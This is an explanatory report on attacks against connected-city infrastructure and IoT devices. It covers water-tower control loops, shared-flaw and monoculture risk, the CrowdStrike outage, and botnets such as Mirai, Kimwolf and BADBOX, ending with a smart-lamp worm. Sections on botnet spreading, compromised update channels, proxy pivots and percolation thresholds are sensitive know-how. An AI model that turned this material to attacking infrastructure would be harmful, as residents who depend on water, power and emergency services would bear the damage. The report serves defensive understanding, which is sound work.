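# Attacks on connected cities and infrastructure through networks of sensors and devices

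## Which parts of a city are connected, and who controls them?

A connected city runs part of its power, water, traffic and buildings through connected devices, which are physical objects with a processor and a network link, such as cameras, thermostats, meters and cars. Some only measure things. Others open valves, start pumps, change traffic lights or unlock doors, and anyone who can send them commands can make them do so, even without the owner's consent.

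City officials and vendors usually call a connected city a smart city. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and six other security agencies, defines a smart city as one that pools data from across the community to run its infrastructure and connects the computers that manage physical equipment to the networks that collect and analyse the data.

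Control systems were connected to ordinary networks fairly recently. They once ran in isolation, on specialized hardware with their own communication protocols, according to a 2023 security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Low-cost standard networking has since replaced much of that technology. It lets a head office monitor its plants and engineers repair them remotely, but it has also removed much of the isolation. An intruder may now be able to reach one pump, or many pumps if they share a weakness. Specialists call an attack system-wide when the harm comes from many devices or services failing or acting together. In July 2026, attackers struck more than 100 American water systems, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

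### One control loop: the water tower

A small town might pump water up into a tower and let gravity carry it to the taps. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026) associates this layout with smaller American utilities. In the tower, a sensor (a device that measures something physical and reports the reading) measures the height of the water. The reading goes to an industrial controller, which engineers call a programmable logic controller (PLC). This small, rugged computer reads sensors and drives actuators, which are devices that carry out physical actions on command, such as valves and switches. Here, the actuator is the pump that fills the tower.

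The controller holds a short program and a few target values, known as set points. Suppose the set points are six and nine metres. On each pass, the controller compares the latest reading with both. It starts the pump if the water is below six metres and stops it at nine. In between, it leaves the pump as it is, so that the motor does not switch on and off all day. The pump raises the water, the sensor reads the new height, and the next pass begins. NIST calls this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. Such loops can repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes. In *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026), Saman Zonouz, who researches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, describes an industrial controller as a more rugged version of the simple controller in a home thermostat. The same kind of controller can meter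 chlorine into the water at the treatment plant.

The operator works one level above this automatic control. The controller sends the water level, the state of the pump and any alarms over a cellular link to the utility's central computer, and the operator reads them on a screen, perhaps many kilometres away. Commands, such as a new set point or an order to stop the pump, travel back over the same link. Utilities have the link mainly because their staffs are small, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* (2026). With it, one employee can watch a distant tank or respond to an alarm after hours, and a vendor can diagnose a fault without driving to the site.

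If the link drops, the controller can keep filling the tower by itself, and the operator only loses the ability to monitor it. An intruder who gets onto the link and changes the set points does more harm, because the controller then works normally towards the wrong target. In Braham, Minnesota, the tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The town would therefore have some time to repair a stopped pump before water ran short.

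Everything in this example, from the sensor to the operator's screen, is operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that run physical processes rather than office work. The term also covers systems that rely on a person to respond. For example, a door sensor may only raise an alarm, which a guard then goes to check. An intruder who tampers with that sensor still has to get a person to act on a false alarm or ignore a real one.

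### The layers and their owners

The most familiar connected devices are those in homes, such as thermostats, cameras, televisions, speakers and car chargers. The resident owns these devices and is in practice their only administrator, but the manufacturer writes the software and often runs the server through which the resident's phone reaches them. Offices, hospitals and apartment blocks have building automation systems, which can run heating, ventilation, lighting, fire equipment and door locks together. The landlord or a facilities contractor manages these systems.

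Connected equipment on the street includes traffic signals, cameras, parking sensors, street lights and emergency sirens. City departments own much of it, but vendors own and operate some of it and sell the city a service. CISA and its partners warn that the city's network staff can then lose track of what is on their network, and that nobody may be sure who should respond when something goes wrong.

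Utility plant has the heaviest machinery and the most uneven ownership of any layer of a connected city. The Great Lakes Water Authority, which serves the Detroit region, says in Industry Today that it has five water treatment plants, 40 pump stations and more than 250 remote sites that send pressure, flow, level and valve readings to its control centres. Most American water utilities are much smaller. Tang and colleagues count 49,680 community water systems, meaning those that supply the same people all year round. The 447 largest serve nearly 47 per cent of the population in the count, while the 26,897 smallest, with at most 500 customers each, together serve 1.4 per cent. A large utility may employ specialists for its control systems, and a small one may have a few people who do everything. Some of the smallest work entirely by hand, so no remote attacker can reach them. Ownership of the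 American electricity grid is also divided, and NIST describes thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives.

Communication networks connect the layers, and telephone companies own most of the networks that matter here. Even two pumping stations of the same utility may exchange readings over a telecom company's lines. Berg Insight, a market research firm, put the number of devices on cellular networks at 4.2 billion at the end of 2025, about a third of all mobile subscriptions, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). Three Chinese operators carry about 70 per cent of these devices. The average connection brings in 31 euro cents a month, a price low enough that a contractor can fit a modem to a pump without much thought. During the July attacks, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and installers had put in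 cellular modems that might appear in no records and that routine checks might miss, which would leave a utility unaware of some of the ways into its own network.

The top layer consists of suppliers' cloud platforms, which residents and mayors are least likely to have seen. A platform gathers readings from devices in the field, stores them, and sends commands back. It may run in the utility's own building or in a data centre that the supplier rents in another country. One login can manage thousands of devices, which makes the platform useful to operators but dangerous if an attacker obtains that login. CISA and its partners judge that a single vendor can pose a far greater risk to a smart city than a vendor normally does elsewhere, because many basic services may depend on it.

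One pump can therefore depend on four organisations: the utility that owns it, a contractor that maintains its controller, a phone company that carries its messages and a software firm that relays its commands. The utility is accountable to the public for the water, but it may be unable to correct a fault in the software firm's product, or even to learn of one.

### How many devices there are

IoT Analytics (2026), another market research firm, estimated that the world had 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 45 per cent of them in enterprises. The firm's figure for 2024 was 18.5 billion, and it expects 39 billion in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). These estimates are only precise enough to put the current total at about twenty billion. If the two firms count in the same way, roughly one device in five uses a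 cellular network.

The total number of devices is a poor measure of danger. Transforma Insights forecasts that in 2035 the most numerous types will include electronic shelf labels in shops, connected televisions and smart speakers, with more than three billion devices each in building automation and building lighting. An attacker who hijacks a shelf label can make it show the wrong price, but far more depends on each of the controllers that run pumps and valves, which are a tiny share of the twenty billion. Household devices still matter because an attacker may be able to command very large numbers of them at once.

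### Why the equipment is old and hard to patch

An office computer lasts three to five years, but NIST puts the life of operational technology at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and American University mentions industrial equipment in service for decades. A flaw found today in a common controller may remain in pumping stations well into the 2040s unless the owners install the maker's patch, a correction to the faulty software.

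The computers in a treatment plant are harder to patch than a laptop because the plant runs continuously, and its managers often have to plan any stoppage days or weeks ahead. Before the stoppage, the vendor has to test the new software, and then the utility has to test it with its own process, because a small change in timing can upset a pump or a valve. Some plants must formally revalidate the system afterwards. Often no patch exists, because many of these machines run operating systems that their makers no longer support. Others lack the memory for encryption, activity logs or even password protection. The owner can't always add another company's security product, because that may breach the vendor's terms and end the only support available.

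Whether small utilities protect their equipment depends on money. Tang and colleagues point out that a utility's hardware may work perfectly well but have no means of protection, so the utility can add it only by buying new hardware. A manager who leaves a working controller alone is not necessarily careless, because a botched update would stop the water on a known date, while an attack may never come.

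### What counts as an ordinary cyber-attack

In an ordinary cyber-attack, the attacker tries to steal, alter or block access to one organisation's data. Ransomware, for example, is software that scrambles an organisation's files until the victim pays. CISA and its partners expect smart cities to face ransomware too, as well as theft of infrastructure data and trade secrets, and attacks meant to destroy.

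Suppose ransomware locks the billing office of the town with the water tower. Customers get their bills late and some of their personal details may leak, but the tower keeps filling. A single management can also disconnect the machines, call in help and restore the files from a backup. According to NIST, office computing staff worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, and a failure usually delays business. In operational technology, human safety comes first and the physical process second, and even a brief stoppage may be unacceptable.

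### What experts believed in 2020

Between July and October 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 76 cybersecurity professionals about nine smart-city technologies, according to Urgent Communications' *UC-Berkeley survey shines light on cybersecurity concerns surrounding smart-city technologies*. Alison Post, a political scientist who co-wrote the report, told Cities Today that local officials receive a barrage of information about how such systems can help with traffic, crime or wasted water. The survey was meant to help officials compare the risks. Respondents ranked each technology by its technical weakness, its appeal to attackers and the harm a successful attack could do. According to Route Fifty's *The riskiest smart city technologies* (2021), the question about attackers referred to foreign governments in particular.

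SEN.news reported that emergency alert systems ranked first on all three measures, followed by street video surveillance and traffic signals. Ten respondents described false emergency messages that set off panic and unrest. Connected waste bins and satellite detection of water leaks were among the safest, according to Route Fifty's *The Riskiest ‘Smart City’ Technologies, According to Cybersecurity Experts* (2021). The respondents thought insiders and foreign nations would be the most effective attackers, ahead of activists, terrorists and thrill-seekers.

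This ranking reflects informed opinion gathered six years before the attacks on American water controllers, and does not count actual incidents. Street cameras came near the top even though they only watch, so bins and satellites did not rank low simply because they only measure.

A larger problem is that the survey ranked the technologies one at a time. CISA and its partners give the example of an intruder who gets into a local government's sensor network and might then reach the emergency alerts, if the city has connected the two. Waste bins are near the bottom of the 2020 ranking and the alert system is at the top, but an intruder could get from a bin to the alerts if a city puts both on one network with nothing to separate them.

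## How does an attack on the whole network differ from an ordinary cyber-attack?

An intruder can move from a connected waste bin to the emergency alert system only if a data link joins the two, and the city can remove that link. Other attacks do not require such a link. Thousands of devices may fail on the same morning without having exchanged a message, and a city's pumps may stop because of damage at a power company the city does not own.

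A weakness can become system-wide under any of four conditions: devices share the same flaw, their combined effect is harmful, they are physically linked, or one service depends on another. A large attack may use several of these.

### Four ways for harm to spread

A shared flaw is a weakness found in many devices, such as a common default password, supplier or network setting. An attacker who can exploit it in one device can exploit it in the others, so they can all fail together even if nothing connects them. In *Class Breaks*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016) compares mechanical door locks with electronic hotel locks. A burglar has to pick each mechanical lock separately, and may fail at the next one, but a design flaw in an electronic lock may let him make a card that opens every door.

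Hijacked devices that would each do too little damage to matter if misused alone can together overwhelm a service. In autumn 2016, a botnet (a large set of hijacked devices that obey one operator) flooded the servers of the internet company Dyn and disrupted many major websites, according to *The (In)Security of Smart Cities* (Kitchin and Dodge, 2019). Each device sent only a small part of the traffic, so its owner might have noticed nothing, and repairing that device alone would have made no difference. A load-altering attack would also depend on the combined effect of many devices, with the attacker switching hijacked electrical appliances together to upset the balance of a power grid.

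Two devices are physically linked when a change at one alters something the other also depends on, such as the pressure in a water main, the frequency of a power grid or the space on a road. Suppose two pumping stations, with different owners and no data connection, feed the same main. If an intruder stops one, the pressure drops and the other has to work harder, perhaps until its own safety switch turns it off. Network diagrams would not show this link. Segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part does not reach the others, would not protect the second station, because the effect travels through the water.

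One service depends on another when it cannot run for long without the other's output, such as electricity, water or a phone signal. In February 2024 a faulty software update brought down the wireless network of the American phone company AT&T. The US Congressional Research Service lists electronic payments, connected cars, parking meters and fire alarms among the disrupted services. The parking meters were affected because they relied on the network, although nobody had damaged them. Engineers call two services interdependent when each needs the other. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures, which cause others in turn.

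### A thousand controllers and one flaw

The shared flaw is the easiest of the four properties to quantify. If each of 1,000 industrial controllers has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, an average of ten will fail.

If the failures are independent, so that one controller's failure doesn't make another more likely, the number of controllers that fail each year stays close to ten. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. In roughly 96 years out of 100, between four and sixteen controllers fail. The chance that fifty or more fail in one year is below one in ten billion billion.

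Now suppose that all 1,000 controllers contain the same flaw, that nothing else can make them fail, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds the flaw and uses it against all of them. Each controller still has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the average is still ten failures a year. But all 1,000 now fail together, in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years.

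A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety. An owner whose controllers share the flaw has a 90 per cent chance of going a decade without a failure, and will look like a better manager than a neighbour who replaces about ten controllers a year.

A shared flaw also makes a bad year worse than the average suggests. If controllers fail independently, a utility with twenty spares runs short less than once in 500 years, usually by one or two. With the shared flaw, it runs short by 980 once in a hundred years, and everyone else with the same controller is probably trying to buy spares that same week.

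*Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management* (2011) treats simultaneous failures as a queueing problem, because machines that fail together wait longer for repair. An earlier analysis, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, explains what this means for costs. Spreading risk normally makes an investor's losses less variable without changing the expected loss. In a computer network, the expected loss itself is higher when every machine runs the same software, so even an owner who is indifferent to risk has a reason to vary it.

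Schneier likens independent failures to burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, and shared flaws to floods and earthquakes, which strike every home or none. Insurers can cover both but must prepare for them differently. Schneier points out that the comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike a flood, looks for gaps in the defences. The 1 per cent in the example therefore depends on more than the controller itself, and it probably rises with the number of controllers that a single discovery would open to attack.

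### Five kinds of weakness in city technology

Kitchin and Dodge sort the weaknesses of city technology into five forms, based on where each weakness comes from. Most of the forms can therefore lead to either an ordinary attack or a system-wide one.

| Form of weakness | What it covers | Is it system-wide? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak software security and encryption | Programming errors, default passwords, devices with too little computing power to encrypt their messages | Yes, if many owners use the same product |
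| Old systems and poor maintenance | Software that may be 20 or 30 years old, including flaws that the maker will never fix | Yes, if the same old product still runs in many places |
| Size and complexity | So many parts and connections that nobody knows every way in | Partly: a connection can let an intruder into a system that was secure on its own |
| Cascades | A failure in one service that brings down others | Always |
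| Human error and sabotage | Staff who open infected emails, wrong settings, disgruntled former employees | Seldom, unless the person can reach many customers' devices |

Kitchin and Dodge recount a case that is an exception to the last row. A former employee of a vehicle retailer disabled customers' cars at random and set off their alarms by altering records in a system for repossessing cars remotely. Resentful former employees are an ordinary problem for employers, but this one could reach a central platform and so harmed drivers across the retailer's customer base.

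The classification has no separate row for harmful combined effects or for the physical link. An inspector who checked each device against the five forms could approve every heater in a city without asking what would happen if they all switched on at once. The classification deals better with cascading failures. Kitchin and Dodge observe that separate systems, each with its own cabling and power supply, keep a failure from spreading, and that an "urban operating system" removes this protection by managing several services together. Cities that buy such systems for their efficiency can therefore also increase their risk of cascading failures.

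### The monoculture argument

The 1,000 controllers share a flaw only because their owners bought the same product. In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), applied the idea to computers and identified Microsoft Windows as the monoculture. The trade association that published the paper had already warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, although it stated in its introduction that the views were the authors' alone.

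Geer and colleagues start from worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm spreads fastest when the machines it reaches are alike, and Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Backup machines protect against random faults, because two machines rarely break down on the same day, but they give little protection against a shared flaw, since whatever disables the first machine can disable its identical backup. Geer and colleagues concluded that only variety would protect critical services and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

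For the 1,000 controllers, the proposal means buying 500 each of two products with unrelated flaws. The average remains ten failures a year. All 1,000 now fail together only once in 10,000 years, but the chance of losing 500 in a year is about 2 per cent, so a serious failure is half as large and twice as frequent as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on the service, since a town that can manage with half its pumps is much safer, while one that needs nearly all of them is worse off.

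Critics mostly objected to the expense and extra work of running different systems. In *Monoculture* (2003), a debate with Daniel Geer, Dave Aucsmith replied that organisations standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that airlines do not mix aircraft types just in case a design defect grounds one of them. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) objected that staff with two systems have two sets of flaws to watch, and that careful patching can already reduce the danger of a mass failure. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asked whether a computing department could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each.

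Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later accepted much of this. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one system run by experts is safer than two run by less expert people, and that two kinds of system are little better than one, whereas a potato crop may have hundreds of varieties. He also thought the original argument had exaggerated how alike computers are. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, updates and settings.

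The objection about patching is weaker for pumps than for offices, because many industrial controllers never receive a patch. Owners may also fail to install the patches that do exist. Geer and colleagues pointed out that the patch against the Slammer worm was six months old when the worm struck. The critics are right about the cost to a single small utility. If its three employees know one make of controller well, it should probably not buy a second. But Geer and colleagues were concerned with whole industries. Ten neighbouring utilities could each use a single make, and the region would still have variety if they did not all choose the same one. However, no utility has much reason to pay extra for a choice that mainly protects its neighbours.

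In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) defend a way to avoid the cost of using several different products. An organization keeps one product, but computers automatically vary each copy, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next. This suits modern computers but is unlikely to help old controllers that don't have enough memory for password protection.

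### Atlanta: large harm from an ordinary attack

In March 2018, ransomware locked the files on about 3,789 City of Atlanta computers, according to a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia (2018), *Atlanta U.S. Attorney Charges Iranian nationals for City Of Atlanta ransomware attack*. The attackers demanded about $51,000 in bitcoin, which the city did not pay. The jail and many departments switched to pen and paper, according to NPR's *Atlanta Working Around The Clock To Fight Off Ransomware Attack* (2018). The BBC's *Ransomware hits Atlanta police dashcam footage* reports that the attack disabled more than 140 applications wholly or partly, that the municipal courts closed for several weeks, and that the police permanently lost years of video. The city set aside an extra $9.5 million for the recovery.

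This was a disaster for the city government, but the harm largely stayed inside it. NPR, citing the Associated Press, reported that the attack did not affect police and fire emergency response, the safety of the water supply or airport safety. The locked computers had no physical link to a pump or a runway, and the essential services could run without the offices. The simultaneous failure of 3,789 computers resembles the effect of a shared flaw, but one organization owned them all and could disconnect and rebuild them without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

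### CrowdStrike: a system-wide failure with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update for software that protects Windows computers. The update contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of data, but the program on the customers' machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program tried to read the missing item from beyond the end of its data, which crashed the computer. The company's tests had missed the mismatch partly because they accepted any value in the 21st place. CrowdStrike also found that it should have released such updates in stages, starting with a few machines, and it has since changed its system to do so.

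Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by many companies that run critical services. A regulator who looked only at CrowdStrike's share of all Windows computers would not have seen a monoculture. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use the faulty file, so a mix of operating systems did help the organisations that had one.

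Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware, so they could measure the CrowdStrike outage as it happened. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. These figures count interrupted services rather than harmed patients, because scanning from outside can't show whether staff found a way to keep working. Repair was slow because someone had to go to each affected computer, and some hospital services were down for more than 48 hours.

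The failure also reached services that depended on those computers. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that emergency call centres in Phoenix and Portland had to handle calls by hand, and that police in Middletown, Ohio, gave out alternative phone numbers because emergency calls were not getting through. It also reports that the outage affected automatic fire alarms in Ocean City, Maryland.

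This failure had two of the four properties, even though it was not a cyber-attack. Millions of machines had the same flaw, and public services could not work normally without those machines. An attacker who gained control of a similar update service could cause the same failure on purpose and choose when it happened.

### Where the boundary is blurred

Some attacks on a single organisation disrupt a whole system because too many others rely on it. Tully and colleagues give the example of Change Healthcare, a company that served a large share of American healthcare providers. A ransomware attack on it caused national disruption, although the method was as ordinary as the one used against Atlanta. In 2003, Geer and colleagues had already distinguished attacks on unique and indispensable targets like this from attacks that spread between similar machines. They thought society could protect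 the unique targets by concentrating its defences on them. That requires knowing in advance which companies they are.

An attack on one organisation can also harm others that were not attacked. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links a ransomware attack to disruptions at nearby emergency departments, which have to treat patients who can't go to their usual hospital. A neighbouring hospital with empty beds would absorb these patients, so an attack that would be ordinary in a quiet week may affect the whole system during an epidemic.

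A long series of attacks can be ordinary or system-wide, depending on whether the victims are hit at the same time. Federal authorities say that the two men charged over the Atlanta attack harmed more than 200 victims and caused over $30 million in losses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If the victims are hit one at a time, each can call on outside specialists and borrow help from its neighbours, and the series remains a collection of ordinary attacks. If they are hit together, that help runs out. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, which diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. Although the NHS is a single health service, the attack was system-wide because an ambulance turned away from one infected hospital might arrive at another that was also infected.

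## How does one attacker gain control of thousands of devices?

The WannaCry program broke into 80 hospitals by automatically repeating the same break-in wherever it found the same flaw. Attackers usually take over large numbers of connected devices the same way. They can also take over a single point, such as a factory or a supplier's server, that already reaches every device of one kind.

### The routes in

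The simplest way is to try a product's factory password on every unit reachable from the internet, which works wherever nobody has changed it. Investigators of an attack on dozens of sites in Poland also found shared logins. If the password is strong, an unpatched software flaw can work just as well.

Other devices carry malware (malicious software) from the start. BADBOX 2.0, a botnet made up largely of cheap internet televisions and TV boxes, grew in three ways, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Some devices had the malware before sale, some downloaded it from the criminals' server when first switched on, and some got it from an app in an unofficial store. In a newer case, the manufacturer itself seems to have been responsible. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports Google's conclusion that the Chinese manufacturer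 Videostrong built hidden access into its own TV boxes and sold that access to criminals. Google requires manufacturers to pass security tests, but this malware loaded just after the box first started, and changing the password would not have protected buyers from it.

An intruder who takes over a supplier's cloud account or update channel doesn't have to search for devices, because the devices already take commands from the supplier's platform and install any update that looks genuine. CrowdStrike accidentally distributed a faulty file through such a channel. This route is probably harder than guessing passwords across a million unguarded cameras, because a supplier has only one server to guard and can pay specialists to do it.

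Infection can also pass from one device to the next. A home router normally stops strangers on the internet from reaching the devices behind it, and many owners rely on that protection. But many TV boxes contain software for a residential proxy service, which rents out the household's internet connection so that customers' traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet used a weakness in these services to reach other devices in the same homes. Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf infected millions of TV boxes very quickly. Some people knowingly install such software, and Google warns consumers about apps that offer to pay for their "unused bandwidth".

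### Mirai, 2016

The Mirai botnet spread using only factory passwords, and at its peak it had infected about 600,000 devices at one time. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its history from August 2016 to February 2017. The researchers monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and identified the search messages Mirai sent there by a pattern that each one carried. They estimated the botnet's size by counting the devices that were searching at the start of each hour. They saw Mirai messages from 55.4 million addresses, but that figure overstates the number of infected devices because internet providers keep reassigning addresses.

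Each device infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses at random and tried factory logins from a list of 62. When a login worked, the infected device reported the new one to a server, a separate program installed Mirai on it, and it began searching as well. On 1 August 2016, after a preliminary search of about two hours from a single address, 834 devices began searching within a minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

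Mirai spread slowly by the standards of earlier worms. The number of infected devices at first doubled every 75 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and nine for Blaster. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices' weak processors and slow connections, or the small number of logins Mirai tried, may have slowed it.

Through September, Mirai controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Researchers could identify the device type or maker from only about a third of the responses they examined, and most of the devices they identified were routers, security cameras and video recorders. Ten network operators accounted for 44 per cent of the infections. Which devices Mirai infected depended largely on the market shares and design decisions of a handful of electronics manufacturers.

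Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send a target so much traffic that it can't answer its real users. In September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits per second, one of the largest such attacks on record at the time. On 30 September the program's source code appeared on a public forum, and rival operators built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers. The group that attacked Dyn in October was not the one that had attacked Krebs, so seizing the original servers would not have prevented the Dyn outage.

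The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after one version had begun to exploit a flaw in home routers. More than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. The company soon patched the routers, and the extra infections died away. By late February about 100,000 devices remained infected. The number had fallen by 98.5 per cent in Telefónica Colombia's network, which had once held the most infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues take such falls as a sign that some network operators had intervened. The FBI traced the original program to three men, who pleaded guilty in 2017 and 2018, by which time anyone could copy the code.

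### The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare (2025), a company that shields websites from floods of traffic, estimated that the Aisuru botnet held between one and four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. Its largest flood that quarter reached 29.7 terabits (trillion bits) per second. The next quarter, Aisuru and Kimwolf produced a flood of 31.4 terabits per second, which PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) describes as the largest publicly disclosed. It would have filled 314,000 home connections of 100 megabits per second. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* puts the record in mid-May 2025 at 7.3 terabits per second. The 2016 flood against Krebs was about a fiftieth the size of the 31.4-terabit flood.

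Much smaller floods also do damage. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that a single website may fail at 100 megabits per second and most unprotected data centres at 100 gigabits per second. The largest floods may last less than a minute, too short for a person to respond, but the services they hit can take hours or days to recover fully.

The Kimwolf botnet controlled more than 1.8 million devices in December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), which relays findings by the Chinese laboratory XLab. Krebs on Security reported more than two million by January 2026. Figures for the botnet's activity are much less certain. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November, while American court documents allege a little over 25,000 in total, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. Antonakakis and colleagues had a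 similar problem on a smaller scale with the Mirai botnet. They recorded 64,000 commands, but found 15,194 attacks after merging the repeats.

BADBOX 2.0 was larger than either, with more than 10 million devices, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Its operators used it mainly for advertising fraud, which earns the most when the television's owner doesn't notice it. Videostrong's boxes formed a similar botnet called XCPE. Google counted 1.3 million of these boxes, and Krebs on Security reports that the same malware turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and remote healthcare devices.

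### What police and courts achieved

On 19 March 2026 American investigators seized internet domains and servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while Canadian and German police acted against the people who ran them. The four botnets contained more than three million devices and received over 300,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he faces charges in both countries and up to ten years in prison if an American court convicts him.

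It is hard to say how much the March seizures reduced the flooding. Cloudflare blocked 130 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second, just after the seizures, and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) thinks the fall in the third quarter may reflect the police action, but the delay makes that doubtful, and 251 is still nearly twice the first-quarter figure. The comparison is also imperfect because attackers changed methods during the spring, bouncing more of their traffic off other people's badly configured servers. Botnets certainly survived, since traffic of the Mirai type made up 46.5 per cent of the data in the network floods that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter, ten years after Mirai first appeared.

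Closing the route that Kimwolf used may have weakened it as much as seizing its servers. Dozens of proxy services fixed the weakness after Synthient, a small company that tracks such services, published its research in January 2026. Krebs on Security reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose floods were easier for network operators to manage.

Companies have also gone to court. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports that Google's action against the proxy network IPIDEA took millions of devices out of criminal use but disabled only part of the network. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it had cut its ties with Videostrong and taken legal action against the domains and servers behind XCPE. It expects criminals to lose access to at least ten million more devices. Seizing a server does not repair the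 TV boxes, and whether anyone has to repair them depends on device security law.

### When an infection sustains itself

Suppose each infected device infects 0.8 others on average before its owner restarts it or a patch arrives. The first device leads to 0.8 new infections, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 devices. At a rate of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The outbreak ends by itself at any rate below 1, but an attacker who starts with 10,000 devices at a rate of 0.8 would still infect about 50,000 in total.

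If each infected device infects more than one other on average, the expected total number of infections has no limit. At an average of 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one device is expected to add more than 3,000 infections in the twentieth round, bringing the total to nearly 10,000. An outbreak from a single device can still die out early by chance. This happens about four times in ten if the number of victims per device varies randomly around 1.5 (a Poisson distribution), so attackers do better to start with many devices.

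Growth slows as the infection spreads, because more attempts reach devices that are already infected. If each infected device initially infects 1.5 others on average, that number drops to 1 once a third of the vulnerable devices are infected. Patching a third of them beforehand also lowers it to 1, so the outbreak cannot take off. If each infected device initially infects 5 others, owners would have to patch four-fifths of the vulnerable devices to prevent an outbreak.

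### The smart-lamp study

Mirai could try any internet address in the world, but an infection that spreads by short-range radio can reach only nearby devices. It can cross a city only if the city's devices are close enough together.

Ronen, Shamir and colleagues, in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, built a worm that spread between popular Philips household lamps over the lamps' own radio. Because this traffic never passed through the internet, internet-based protections could not detect or stop it. The researchers' abstract, reprinted in Boing Boing's *A lightbulb worm could take over every smart light in a city* (2016), describes the two weaknesses the worm relied on. The lamps were meant to accept a new controller only at very close range, but a programming error made it possible to bypass that check. Philips also protected its software updates with one key for all the lamps, which the researchers recovered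 using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. Anyone with that key can make a false update look genuine.

The team tested the infection on real lamps and calculated how it would spread across a city. Where lamps are sparse, they form small clusters, and the worm can't spread beyond the cluster it infects. As people install more lamps, the clusters join up, until at a fairly sharp threshold one cluster spans the whole city. The team estimated this threshold at about 15,000 lamps for a city the size of Paris.

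Percolation theory, the mathematics of such clusters, gives the same answer. For points scattered at random over a flat area, the threshold comes when each point has an average of about 4.5 others within range. This number is well above 1 because a lamp's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, so many of the lamps the worm can reach are already infected. Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. If the radio carries 100 metres, each lamp covers a circle of 0.0314 square kilometres, so the threshold for the city is 4.5 × 105 ÷ 0.0314, or roughly 15,000 lamps.

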